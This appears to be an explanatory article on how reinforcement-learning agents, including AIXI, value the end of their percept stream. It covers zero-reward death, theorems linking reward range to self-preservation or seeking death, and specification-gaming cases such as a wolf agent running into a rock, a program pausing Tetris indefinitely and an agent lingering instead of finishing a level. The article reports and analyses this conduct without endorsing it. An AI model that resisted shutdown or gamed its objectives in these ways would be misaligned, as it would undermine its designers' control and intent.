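# Zero reward forever: how reinforcement-learning agents treat the end of their percepts

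## What does it mean for an agent's stream of percepts to end?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn what to do from numerical rewards. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward from its environment, and it tries to make its total reward as large as possible. Much of the theory assumes that this exchange goes on forever or stops at a point the programmer chose. A machine in the physical world can also stop because someone cuts the power or a weight falls on the computer. The agent then receives nothing more, and theorists have to decide what reward to assign to the time that follows. They usually assign zero reward for all later time.

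### The loop of actions and percepts

The standard setting divides time into steps. At step t the agent chooses an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. For a cleaning robot, the action might be a command to the wheels, the observation a camera frame, and the reward a number that a supervisor types in. The record a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ is the history. A policy is a rule that takes any history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment is a rule that takes a history and the action that follows it and returns a probability for each possible next percept.

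*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) sets out the loop in this form for general reinforcement learning, where "general" means that the next percept may depend on the whole history. Textbooks usually assume that the environment's current state contains everything relevant to the future, and they often let the agent restart after a failure. Without those assumptions, a mistake at step 3 can still matter at step 3,000, and some mistakes cannot be fixed.

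In Kim and Lee's version, the probabilities for the next percept always sum to 1 and every complete interaction is an infinite sequence, so the stream cannot end. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) allows it to end. The paper defines an agent as dying at step t if the environment produces no percept eₜ after the action aₜ. The agent then takes no further actions, because a policy accepts only histories that end in a percept.

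The end of the percept stream is different from a run of blank percepts. If the robot's camera breaks and every later frame is black, the agent still receives an observation and a reward at each step, and it goes on choosing actions. After the stream ends, the agent receives no observation or reward. It also receives no percept marking the end, so it can never look back on the end and correct its beliefs about it. The end affects the agent's decisions only beforehand, through how likely the agent predicts it to be.

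### Value and discounting

An agent compares policies by their value, the expected discounted sum of future rewards:

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E stands for the average over everything the environment might do, weighted by probability. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take γ = 0.5 and a policy that earns a reward of 1 at the first step for certain, a reward of 1 at the second step with probability 0.5 (otherwise 0), and a reward of 1 at the third step with probability 0.8 (otherwise 0). Suppose that no reward follows after that. The value is

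1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.45.

If the stream were certain to stop after the second percept, the last term would drop out of the sum, leaving 1.25, the same as if the third reward were zero.

Calculating step by step gives the same number. From the second step onward, the policy is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The value at the start is the first reward plus γ times that value, or 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. This recursive form is the Bellman equation, and it lets an agent plan by working backward from later steps. Many authors, including Kim and Lee, also multiply the whole sum by 1 − γ, which turns 1.45 into 0.725. This keeps every value between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range, and it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

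Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and also rules out a kind of endless delay. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment in which only the agent's first press of a button is rewarded, and a press at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. Without discounting, this environment has no best policy, because waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly.

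The discount factor also determines how far away an end can be and still matter. Kim and Lee define the effective horizon as the number of steps after which the remaining rewards can together change the value by no more than some small amount. If that amount is 0.01, the horizon is 7 steps for γ = 0.5, 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 459 steps for γ = 0.99. An agent with γ = 0.5 is therefore almost indifferent between a stream that stops at step 8 and one that never stops.

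### Forecasts that fall short of 1

Ordinary probabilities for the next percept sum to 1 because we assume that another percept will come. Without that assumption, the sum may be less than 1. Suppose the robot's next percept can be "floor clean" or "floor dirty", and a forecast gives these probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The sum is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of 1.

A forecast of this kind is a semimeasure. It gives every finite sequence of percepts a probability, the probability that the stream begins with that sequence, and the probabilities of all the one-step continuations add up to at most the probability of the sequence itself. The missing 0.2 is the semimeasure loss at that step. In Martin and colleagues' definition,

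L = 1 − Σ ν(e | history, action),

where the Greek letter ν (nu) stands for the forecast and the sum runs over all possible percepts e.

The loss compounds, so if it is 0.2 at every step, the forecast gives probability 0.8 to streams with at least one percept, 0.64 to streams with at least two and 0.512 to streams with at least three. Wyeth and Hutter prove that exactly one ordinary probability distribution matches such a forecast once finite streams count as possible outcomes alongside infinite ones. In this example, that distribution gives probability 0.2 to a stream with no percepts, 0.16 to a stream that stops after one and 0.128 to a stream that stops after two. When the loss is constant, streams that never stop have probability zero. The loss can also occur at a single step. Wyeth and Hutter give a forecast for binary digits that loses half its probability before the first digit and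 none afterwards, so an empty sequence and an endless one are equally likely.

Martin and colleagues interpret the loss at each step as the probability of death at that step. They point out that this reading is flexible, because however the risk of death depends on the history, infinitely many semimeasures have losses exactly equal to those risks. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a different reading, in which the missing probability means only that a hypothesis has stopped making predictions.

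### AIXI and its mixture of environments

Semimeasures come into this subject mainly through AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. Designers usually give an agent some knowledge of its surroundings in advance, such as the rules of a game or the plan of a building. AIXI starts without any. Its hypotheses are all the environments that are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate their probabilities from below, with estimates that never fall and that approach the true figure in the limit. AIXI forecasts percepts with a weighted mixture of all these environments:

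ξ(percepts, given actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(percepts, given actions)

The weight depends on K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment ν, or the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. An environment with a ten-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a twenty-bit program about one in a million. After each percept, AIXI shifts weight toward the environments that gave it a high probability. AIXI then takes the action with the highest value under the updated mixture, assuming it will also choose well later.

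*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as an agent that maximises its average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. The paper therefore treats AIXI as the upper bound of a measure of intelligence based on that average. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. Theorists use it to work out what a very capable reward-maximiser would do in principle, but a real system may behave differently.

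Some programs produce forecasts for a while and then run forever without producing another, which leaves some probability unassigned. Wyeth and Hutter note that no algorithm can filter out these programs. A mixture that an algorithm can approximate by going through the list of all programs must therefore include them and their unassigned probability.

If any hypothesis in AIXI's mixture gives probabilities that sum to less than 1, the mixture's probabilities also sum to less than 1. For example, a mixture might contain one hypothesis with weight 0.75 whose probabilities sum to 1, and another with weight 0.25 that gives the cleaning robot's probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The mixture's probabilities then sum to 0.95, and the missing 0.05 is the weighted average of the two hypotheses' losses, 0 and 0.2. The mixture therefore determines how much probability is missing at every step, even though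 AIXI was not given a hypothesis about death.

### Worth, probability and the body

Cole Wyeth, who works with Hutter on the theory of AIXI, wrote in a forum comment under his own post about a modified AIXI that the end of the agent's percept stream counts as "0 reward forever". Zero is usually the worst possible reward, though not for every author. A reader had objected that people who believed in an immortal soul also had pain to stop them from harming themselves, and that early Christianity had to declare suicide a sin because it looked like a shortcut to heaven. Wyeth replied that AIXI does not believe in heaven. He added that it is unclear whether AIXI would expect the destruction of its body to end the stream, but he thought it would under some conditions.

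This remark is informal and unproven, but it separates two questions that the word "death" easily merges: what value the end of the stream has for the agent, and whether the agent connects that end with damage to its body. The probability the agent assigns to the end is a third question.

A small environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous" illustrates the difference between worth and probability. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with no risk of ending the stream. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is an even chance that the stream ends before the percept arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 has value 1, while always choosing action 2 has value 2/3, because the chance that the stream is still going halves at each step.

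If the risk of action 2 falls from one half to one fifth and nothing else changes, the value of the risky policy rises to 4/3 and it becomes the better one (the two policies break even at a risk of one third). Changing what the end is worth can have the same effect. If the risk stayed at one half but every step after the end counted as 0.5 instead of 0, the two policies would tie at 1. Above 0.5, the agent would do better to take the risk, even though its chance of survival would be as poor as before. Someone who sees only that an agent chooses action 2 therefore cannot tell whether the agent assigns the end a low probability or a high value.

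The perilous environment does not include a body, and its stream ends after action 2 because Wyeth and Hutter specified it that way. A robot can link being wrecked to the end of its percepts only through its hypotheses. Suppose that action 2 tips a heavy weight onto the cabinet that houses the robot's computer, and that the robot has never seen anything strike the cabinet. One hypothesis predicts no further percepts. Another predicts black frames and zero reward forever, an absorbing state with the same value as an end even though percepts keep arriving. A third predicts that the robot will see a flattened cabinet and receive rewards as usual. The robot's experience so far is consistent with all three. A general belief that streams often end would not settle which is right, since the robot could hold that belief and still think the cabinet irrelevant.

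*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because, in its hypotheses, the agent interacts with the environment from outside and nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy. The paper compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI can still learn a great deal about the robot's camera and wheels, and about the cabinet as an object in the room, but it has no hypothesis in which the cabinet computes its choices. This leads to the anvil problem, the objection that such an agent may destroy its own hardware because it cannot represent that hardware as doing its thinking. Some of AIXI's hypotheses may still predict that percepts stop when the cabinet breaks. Their weight would depend on what the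 agent has seen and on how simply a program can express the connection.

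## Why is the end of the stream counted as zero reward forever?

The end of the stream counts as zero reward forever because agents calculate value by adding up rewards. A percept that never arrives adds nothing to the sum, just like a percept with a reward of zero. Textbooks make the zero explicit by including a special final state in the task, but AIXI gets the same result without one.

### A final state that pays nothing

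Some tasks break up naturally into episodes, such as games of chess, while others go on without limit, such as the control of a chemical plant. One can add up the rewards of an episode through its last step, but the sum for an endless task usually needs discounting to stay finite. Textbooks cover both kinds with one formula by treating every task as endless. They give each episode an absorbing terminal state, where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward whatever it does.

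Take an episode with rewards of 2, 0 and 5 and a discount factor of 0.9. If we stop the sum at the third step, we get

2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.05.

If we continue the sum through the terminal state, we add 0.729 × 0, then 0.6561 × 0, and so on, so the total is still 6.05. Working backward with the Bellman equation from a terminal state worth 0 gives the same answer.

Any constant reward other than zero would change the episode's total. A terminal state that gave a reward of 1 at every step would add 0.729 + 0.6561 + … = 7.29, which is more than the total from the episode itself. Without discounting, it would add an infinite amount.

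In a textbook task, the reward for the final step reflects how good or bad the ending is, and the zeros that follow are the same for every ending. A chess program that wins and one that loses enter the same terminal state, but the winner might get +1 for its final move and the loser −1. A programmer can therefore make the agent avoid an ending by attaching a penalty to the last step. This is impossible under Martin and colleagues' definition of death, because the percept that would have carried the penalty never arrives.

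### Discounting as a chance of stopping

A discount factor can represent the risk of an end, an interpretation that goes back to game theory. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced what *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes as the first general dynamic model of a game. Two players move at the same time, and their moves and the current state determine how much one player pays the other and how likely each state is to come next. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) restates the model with a terminal state that play can never leave and has a positive chance of entering after every pair of moves. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Stochastic game*, such a game therefore ends with probability 1 after a finite number of steps, and each player's expected pay-off is finite.

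Suppose that a player receives 1 at every step and that the game then stops with a chance of 0.1. The first payment is certain, the second has probability 0.9, the third 0.81, and the expected total is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / 0.1 = 10.

An endless game with guaranteed payments of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 has the same total. More generally, if no payment is larger than M and the chance of stopping is always at least s, the expected total is at most M/s, and the part that comes after step t is at most (1 − s)ᵗ × M/s. In the example, everything after the first 50 steps is worth only about 0.05.

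The chance of stopping also ensures that each state has exactly one value. Kalogiannis proves this by starting from arbitrary guesses at the values and recalculating them from one another. If two sets of guesses differ by at most 10 and s is 0.1, they differ by at most 9 after one recalculation and by at most 8.1 after two, so all guesses converge on the same values. A discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect in an endless task.

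For a given pair of moves, the recalculation takes the immediate payment and adds the value of each possible next state times its probability. The sum leaves out the terminal state, so the probabilities in it add up to 1 minus the chance of stopping. Shapley's model therefore already had probabilities that sum to less than 1, with the missing probability contributing zero value, much as in AIXI's forecasts.

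The same idea applies to a single agent. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* dropped Shapley's assumption that play ends. When one player's moves make no difference, the endless game reduces to a Markov decision process, the textbook model of one agent whose current state contains everything relevant to the future. A discount factor in such a model can stand for a chance of stopping, but only if that chance is the same at every step, whatever the agent does. The reward after the stop must also be zero. If every later step still gave some reward, the expected total in the example would be infinite instead of 10.

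AIXI treats discounting and the risk of an end separately. Its discount weights are part of its definition, while the risk comes from its hypotheses and can depend on its actions. When both are present, the discount weight is multiplied by the probability of continuing. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of stopping after each reward gives the second reward a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and its total falls from 10 to about 5.26.

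### Two definitions of death with the same value

Martin and colleagues compare the end of the percept stream with a death-state. General reinforcement learning works with histories rather than states, so they define the death-state by what the agent receives. They introduce a death-percept, which has an observation and a reward like any other percept. The agent is in the death-state from step t if, whatever it does, it is certain to receive the death-percept at step t and at every later step. Since the agent's actions can no longer change what follows, the observation makes no difference, but the reward sets the value of dying and so affects what the agent does beforehand.

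This seems to leave the theory with two kinds of death, since an environment might contain a death-state and also lose probability at some steps. To remove the duplication, Martin and colleagues take any environment μ whose probabilities may fall short of 1 and construct a second environment, μ′, whose probabilities always sum to 1. The construction has four parts:

- μ′ has one extra percept, the death-percept, with a reward of zero.
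- Every ordinary percept keeps the probability it had in μ.
- The death-percept receives the probability that was missing in μ.
- Once the death-percept has appeared, it appears at every later step with probability 1.

In the cleaning robot's forecast, for example, the death-percept has the missing probability of 0.2. The chance of entering the death-state in μ′ therefore equals the chance that the stream ends in μ.

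Their Theorem 5 states that every policy has the same value in μ as in μ′, whatever ordinary percepts the agent has received so far. The proof writes out the value in μ′ as a single sum. Apart from a constant scaling factor, it is

V = Σ (discount weight of step k) × (reward at step k) × (probability of the percepts up to step k),

where the sum runs over every future step k and every possible sequence of percepts up to that step. Some of these sequences end in an ordinary percept. They cannot contain a death-percept anywhere, because only more death-percepts can follow one, and so they have the same probabilities in μ′ as in μ. The remaining sequences end in a death-percept. Their reward at step k is zero, so their terms vanish however probable they are. What is left is exactly the sum for μ.

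Since the equality holds for every policy, policies rank in the same order in both environments, and a value-maximising agent behaves the same way in both. The agent's policy must also specify actions for histories that contain a death-percept, which never occur in μ, but it can specify any actions there because they no longer have any effect.

An agent that uses μ has no death-percept and no reward assigned to dying, but it behaves as if death had a reward of zero, "even though that value is nowhere explicitly represented", as Martin and colleagues put it. If an action is certain to end the stream, every percept that could follow it has probability zero, so every term in the sum is zero and the action has value zero. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without an explicit representation of it, let alone one that its designers could recognise.

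Martin and colleagues also argue that the agreement between the two definitions should give us confidence that both capture something fundamental about an agent's death. The theorem supports this only weakly. They set the death-reward in μ′ to zero, which makes the two values match. The proof shows that missing percepts and zero-reward percepts are interchangeable for an agent that maximises this sum, but not that zero is the right value for death or that missing probability has to mean death.

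### An older formula that ignored streams that end

The zero also depends on the agent's formula for value, and AIXI originally had a different one. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls the older formula the iterative value function and the newer one the recursive value function. The iterative value function sums the rewards up to a distant horizon, multiplies each total by the probability that the percepts continue that far, and then moves the horizon to infinity. Leike and Hutter observed in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that the older formula in effect "conditions on surviving forever".

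Suppose that action A gives a reward of 1 and the stream then stops, while action B gives a reward of 0.1 followed by endless percepts with zero reward. Leaving discounting aside, the recursive formula values A at 1 and B at 0.1. The iterative formula also values B at 0.1, but it values A at 0, even though the agent receives the reward, because no stream that begins with A reaches a distant horizon. Leike and Hutter prove that when the forecast probabilities can sum to less than 1, an agent using the iterative formula does not in general maximise its expected reward.

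Under the recursive formula, the agent keeps the discounted rewards it earned before the interaction stopped. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as the formula's intended meaning. If the forecasts always sum to 1, the choice of formula makes no difference.

Leike and Hutter say they also use the recursive formula because it improves their results on how close AIXI comes to being computable. The current treatment of the end of the stream therefore comes partly from a choice that had little to do with death.

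### The perilous environment worked through

In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1, and always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3. Action 1 safely gives a reward of 1 at each step, so its value is the sum of the discount weights. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the stream ends first. An agent that always chooses action 2 therefore receives its reward at step t only if the stream has survived t separate risks, which has a probability of 2^(−t). The discount weight is also 2^(−t), so step t contributes 2 × 2^(−t) × 2^(−t) to the value.

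| Step | Discount weight | Chance that the percept arrives under action 2 | Contribution if the agent always chooses 2 | Contribution if the agent always chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/128 | 1/16 |
| All steps | | | 2/3 | 1 |

Each contribution from action 2 is a quarter of the one before, so the total is (1/2) / (1 − 1/4) = 2/3.

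The two policies have the same expected reward at the first step, since an even chance of 2 averages 1, the same as the reward for action 1. Action 2 is worse only because the agent may never receive the later rewards. If V is the value of continuing from the next step, action 1 is worth 1/2 + V/2 and action 2 is worth 1/2 + V/4. Because V is positive, action 1 is better at every step, whatever the agent plans to do afterwards. Even taking action 2 just once, then action 1 forever, gives only 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

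The version with a death-state gives the same numbers. At step 3, an agent that always chooses action 2 receives a reward of 2 with probability 1/8 and the death-percept's reward of 0 with probability 7/8. Its expected reward is 1/4, and multiplying by the discount weight of 1/8 gives 1/32, as in the table. The iterative formula would give this policy a value of 0, because the chance of surviving to a distant horizon shrinks toward zero.

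The timing of the last reward matters a great deal in this example. In Shapley's games, the payment for a pair of moves counts even if the game stops immediately afterwards. If the perilous environment worked that way, the first reward from action 2 would be certain, the second would have probability 1/2 and the third 1/4. Always choosing action 2 would then be worth

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3,

and the risky policy would beat the safe one. The chance of an end at each step would be unchanged, and so would the zero for all the time after it. The only difference is that the agent would receive one more reward before the stream stopped.

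In the perilous environment, every reward is at least 1 until the stream ends, so the zero reward afterwards is worse than anything the agent could receive before then. If the environment's rewards were all negative, zero would be better than any of them.

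## When does an agent seek the end, and when does it avoid it?

An agent that can end its percept stream does so if every alternative is worth less than zero, and keeps going if some alternative is worth more. The reward after the end is fixed at zero, but the designer chooses the other rewards. Lowering them all by the same amount can therefore turn an agent that avoids the end into one that seeks it, and raising them can do the reverse.

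### Adding a constant to every reward

In an endless task, adding a constant to every reward has no effect on behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding c to each reward raises the value of every policy by

c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = 10c,

so the policies keep their ranking. When the stream can end, a policy gains c only at the steps the agent lives to see. A policy whose stream stops after three steps gains 2.71c, while one whose stream never stops gains the full 10c.

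Suppose that policy A gives a single reward of 4 and the stream then ends, while policy B gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. A is worth 4 and B is worth 10, so the agent chooses B. If we subtract 2 from every reward, A is worth 2 and B is worth −10, so the agent chooses A. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the agent's choice. If we double the original rewards, A is worth 8 and B is worth 20, and the time after the end still counts as zero.

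Martin and colleagues call this dependence on the reward range surprising, because the usual theory of reinforcement learning treats rewards that differ only by a constant as equivalent. The equivalence holds again if the designer replaces the end of the stream with a death-state and shifts its reward along with the others. Subtracting 2 at every step, including those after death, makes A worth −16 and B worth −10, so B is worth 6 more than A, as it was originally. This fix is not available for an agent whose forecast probabilities just sum to less than 1, because it has no death-reward to shift.

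### The perilous environment with shifted rewards

In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, the agent chooses between a safe reward of 1 and a risky reward of 2, with an even chance that the stream ends before it receives the risky one. Adding c to both rewards raises the value of the safe policy by c, but raises the value of the risky policy by only (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) × c = c/3, because the stream may end before the agent receives the later additions. The safe policy is therefore worth 1 + c and the risky one (2 + c)/3.

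| Constant added | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 | Always choosing 1 | Always choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1/3 |

The two policies tie at c = −1/2, and the agent prefers the risky one when c is lower. Lowering every reward by 1/2 has the same effect on the agent's choice as leaving the rewards alone and counting each step after the end as 0.5, because both raise the value of each step after the end by 1/2 relative to the rewards before it.

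Both rewards are still positive when the preference flips. At c = −3/4, for instance, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1/4, while action 2 gives 5/4 but risks ending the stream. The agent chooses action 2 because its reward is five times as large, not because it is trying to end the stream.

We can distinguish accepting a risk from seeking the end by adding a third action that is certain to end the stream and so has value 0. The agent does not take this action while c is above −2, because one of the other two policies is worth more than zero. Below −2 both are worth less than zero, so the agent ends the stream at once. Without the third action, it would choose action 2 repeatedly, receiving a small penalty each time the stream continued.

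### Two theorems about certain death

Martin and colleagues prove general versions of these results for an agent they call AIμ. This agent takes the action with the highest value and, unlike AIXI, knows its true environment μ from the start. The proofs assume that rewards are bounded and that, after any history, at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

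Theorem 7 states that if no reward is negative, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. Such an action has a value of zero. By assumption, some other action has a non-zero value, which must be positive because no reward is negative, so the fatal action cannot be the best one.

Theorem 8 covers the opposite case. If all rewards are negative and at least one available action leads to certain immediate death, AIμ takes such an action. Any other action leaves some chance of another percept, which would bring a negative reward that no later reward could offset. Its value is therefore less than zero, which is the value of certain death.

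The rewards in Theorem 8 must be strictly negative. Martin and colleagues sometimes give the reward range as −1 to 0, but if a reward of exactly 0 is possible, an action might lead to zero reward at every later step. That action would have the same value as death, so the agent could choose either. Theorem 7 can allow rewards of zero because its proof assumes that some action is worth more than zero.

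Neither theorem covers rewards of both signs. In the perilous environment with the third action added, Theorem 7 applies when c is at least −1 and Theorem 8 applies when c is below −2. When c is between −2 and −1, action 1 brings a loss and action 2 brings a gain, and the agent still refuses the certain end because it can choose action 2. One negative reward doesn't necessarily make an agent seek the end. Suppose an agent must either stop now or accept a reward of −5 followed by 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing is worth −5 + 9 = 4, so the agent continues. With a discount factor of 0.5, continuing is worth −5 + 1 = −4, so the agent stops.

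Theorem 7 applies only to immediate death. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and makes the stream certain to end at the following step, while another gives 0.1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first action is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.2, so the agent takes the first and is certain to die one step later. The theorem doesn't rule out this choice, even though no reward is negative, because the agent still receives one more percept.

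Martin and colleagues conclude that, "in a certain sense", the reward range determines how strongly a universal agent tries to preserve itself. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. They also suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard.

### Non-negative rewards and the willingness to gamble

An agent that avoids certain death may still take a very high risk of it. In the original perilous environment, the value of the risky policy is a third of the reward for action 2. If that reward is raised from 2 to more than 3, the agent chooses action 2 at every step, although no reward is negative. It then receives an average of only one percept before its stream ends, and its chance of receiving ten is 1 in 1,024.

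The reward needed to tempt the agent depends on the risk. If the chance of an end is p each time the agent chooses action 2, the risky policy becomes the better one once action 2 pays more than

(1 + p) / (1 − p)

times as much as action 1. The ratio is 3 for a risk of one half, 19 for a risk of 90% and 199 for a risk of 99%. It grows without limit as the risk approaches certainty, and at p = 1 no reward is large enough, as Theorem 7 requires. Keeping all rewards between 0 and 1 doesn't prevent the gamble. An agent offered a safe reward of 0.004 would still prefer a reward of 1 with a 99% risk, because the second is 250 times as large.

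The agent's choice also depends on how much it discounts the future. The perilous environment's weights correspond to a discount factor of 0.5, which makes the agent very impatient. At a risk of one half, it chooses action 2 if that action's reward is more than 3 times that of action 1. The threshold rises to 11 times with a discount factor of 0.9 and to 101 times with 0.99. A more patient agent takes fewer risks because it has more future reward to lose.

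### Lingering and rushing in a grid world

A standard textbook example shows the same dependence with a robot that must find its way out of a grid. In *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021), the grid has three rows of four squares, and the robot starts in the top left corner. The bottom right square is an exit with a reward of 1, and the square above it is an exit with a reward of −1. The second square of the middle row is a wall. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. A robot that hits a wall or the edge stays where it is.

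Entering any ordinary square gives the robot a fixed reward, and the game ends at an exit. Gao varies the reward for ordinary squares and keeps the exits at 1 and −1:

| Reward for each ordinary square | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Stay in the grid forever and avoid both exits |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Head for the good exit and take no risk of falling into the bad one |
| −0.04 | Head for the good exit, mostly by the safe route, with a small risk of an accident |
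| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take a short route to the good exit, even past the bad one |
| Below −1.6284 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |

Under the most cautious policy that still leaves the grid, a robot next to the bad exit drives into the wall on the side away from the exit. It keeps doing this until it slips up or down. This may take many attempts, but none of them can put the robot in the bad exit. The policy makes sense only while the penalty for each attempt is very small.

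When the reward per square is −0.04, a robot in the third square of the top row does slightly better by going left, the long way round, than by going down, past the bad exit. The expected totals are 0.6511 and 0.6323. If the reward per square falls to −0.05, going down becomes the better choice.

Gao's ranges leave gaps, but the values can be calculated for any reward. As the reward per square falls, the robot first leaves through the bad exit on purpose from the top right corner, directly above it. There it can go down and take −1 or go left and continue. It goes down once the square to the left is worth less than −1, which happens at a reward of about −0.45 per square. At −1.6284, even a robot at the start heads along the top row to the bad exit, because the good exit is one move further away.

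The square to the left of the bad exit is an exception in Gao's diagram for the lowest range. The robot turns down from there toward the good exit, but this is right only for rewards above about −1.65 per square. At −2 per square, the expected total from there is about −3.57 for taking the bad exit and about −3.90 for trying for the good exit.

Gao changes only the rewards for ordinary squares, whereas Theorems 7 and 8 concern the whole range of rewards. Without discounting, this difference doesn't matter for a robot that is certain to leave the grid, because it receives exactly one exit reward, and lowering both exit rewards by the same amount lowers all its totals equally. The example of the robot that stays forever also depends on the lack of discounting. If each square gives 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9, staying forever is worth only 0.1, so a robot next to the good exit would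 do better to take the reward of 1.

### Trained agents that end their episodes

Artificial rewards for survival can strongly affect trained agents. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in some Atari games. In Breakout, for example, an agent that prolongs the game also scores more points. If the rewards are negative, the agent tries to end the episode as quickly as possible. The same effect can bias imitation learning when the rewards an agent infers from demonstrations all have the same sign.

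In a game of wolves and sheep, an agent playing a wolf ended its life to limit its losses. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* bases its account on a Chinese news article, so the evidence is second-hand. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 point for running into a rock, which killed it, and lost 0.1 points every second. After 20,000 rounds of training, it had learned to run into the rock.

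Hitting the rock carries the same penalty as ten seconds of chasing. If a chase lasts 20 seconds and has a probability p of ending in a catch, its expected reward is 10p − 2, which is better than the −1 for hitting the rock only if p is more than 0.1. A wolf that catches sheep less often than that gets more reward by hitting the rock. One of the game's designers attributed this behavior to too little training, and after more training the wolf did learn to catch sheep. The rewards therefore didn't make death the best policy for a skilled wolf. AIμ compares death with the best policy available, but a learning agent compares it with what it can achieve so far, which may be very little early in training.

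Victoria Krakovna's list *Specification Gaming Examples* collects cases in which a system meets the literal terms of its objective in a way its designers didn't intend. In one case, an evolutionary process tended to eliminate strategy-game programs that lost, and several programs developed ways to avoid defeat by crashing the game. Crashing ended the episode, although selection produced this behaviour rather than learning from rewards. Another program on the list avoided defeat at Tetris by pausing the game indefinitely, which kept the episode from ending.

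The list also states that an agent in the Atari game Road Runner kills itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. The original paper, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), gives a different reason. The agent dies at a precise moment because this sends it back to repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than in the second, which takes a long time to master. Losing a life this way doesn't end the agent's stream of percepts and rewards.

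The value to an agent of losing a life in a game depends on the rewards that follow. The curiosity study trained agents without any signal that an episode had ended and rewarded them for reaching situations they could not yet predict well. For these agents, death was an ordinary step that led back to the beginning of the game. They learned to avoid it because they had seen the beginning many times and could already predict it well, so returning there earned them little reward.

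Agents can also avoid an end that their designers want them to reach. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2018 with reward functions learned from data. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level, after which the game ends and the agent can receive no more reward. The learned reward function also gave rewards for getting close to the key. The agent stayed on the top rung, where it could collect those rewards indefinitely, much like the robot that never leaves a grid whose ordinary squares give positive rewards.

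## How do working reinforcement-learning systems handle the end of an episode?

Most working systems set the value of what follows an episode's end to zero in the line of code that updates a state's estimated value, and a programmer has to decide which endings to treat this way. An episode may stop because the task is over or because someone set a time limit. For years, widely used software reported both cases with the same signal.

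### Learning one estimate from the next

A trained agent can't add up an endless stream of rewards, so it learns to estimate the total. After each step, many algorithms move their estimate for the old state toward a target:

target = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

Researchers call this bootstrapping because the learner uses one estimate to correct another. The method applies the Bellman equation with an estimate in place of the true value. If the next state is terminal, the learner uses zero for its value, so the target is just the reward.

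Suppose that a robot receives a reward of 1 at every step of a task that never ends, and that every step looks the same to it. With a discount factor of 0.9 the value is 10, and an estimate of 10 is stable because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Now suppose that the programmer restarts the robot every ten steps and that the code treats each restart as a terminal state. One update in ten then has a target of 1, while the other nine have a target of 1 + 0.9V. The estimate settles at

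V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, or about 5.26.

An agent with a real 0.1 chance of stopping after each reward has exactly this value, so the robot values the future as if it had that chance of stopping, even though it is in no danger of doing so.

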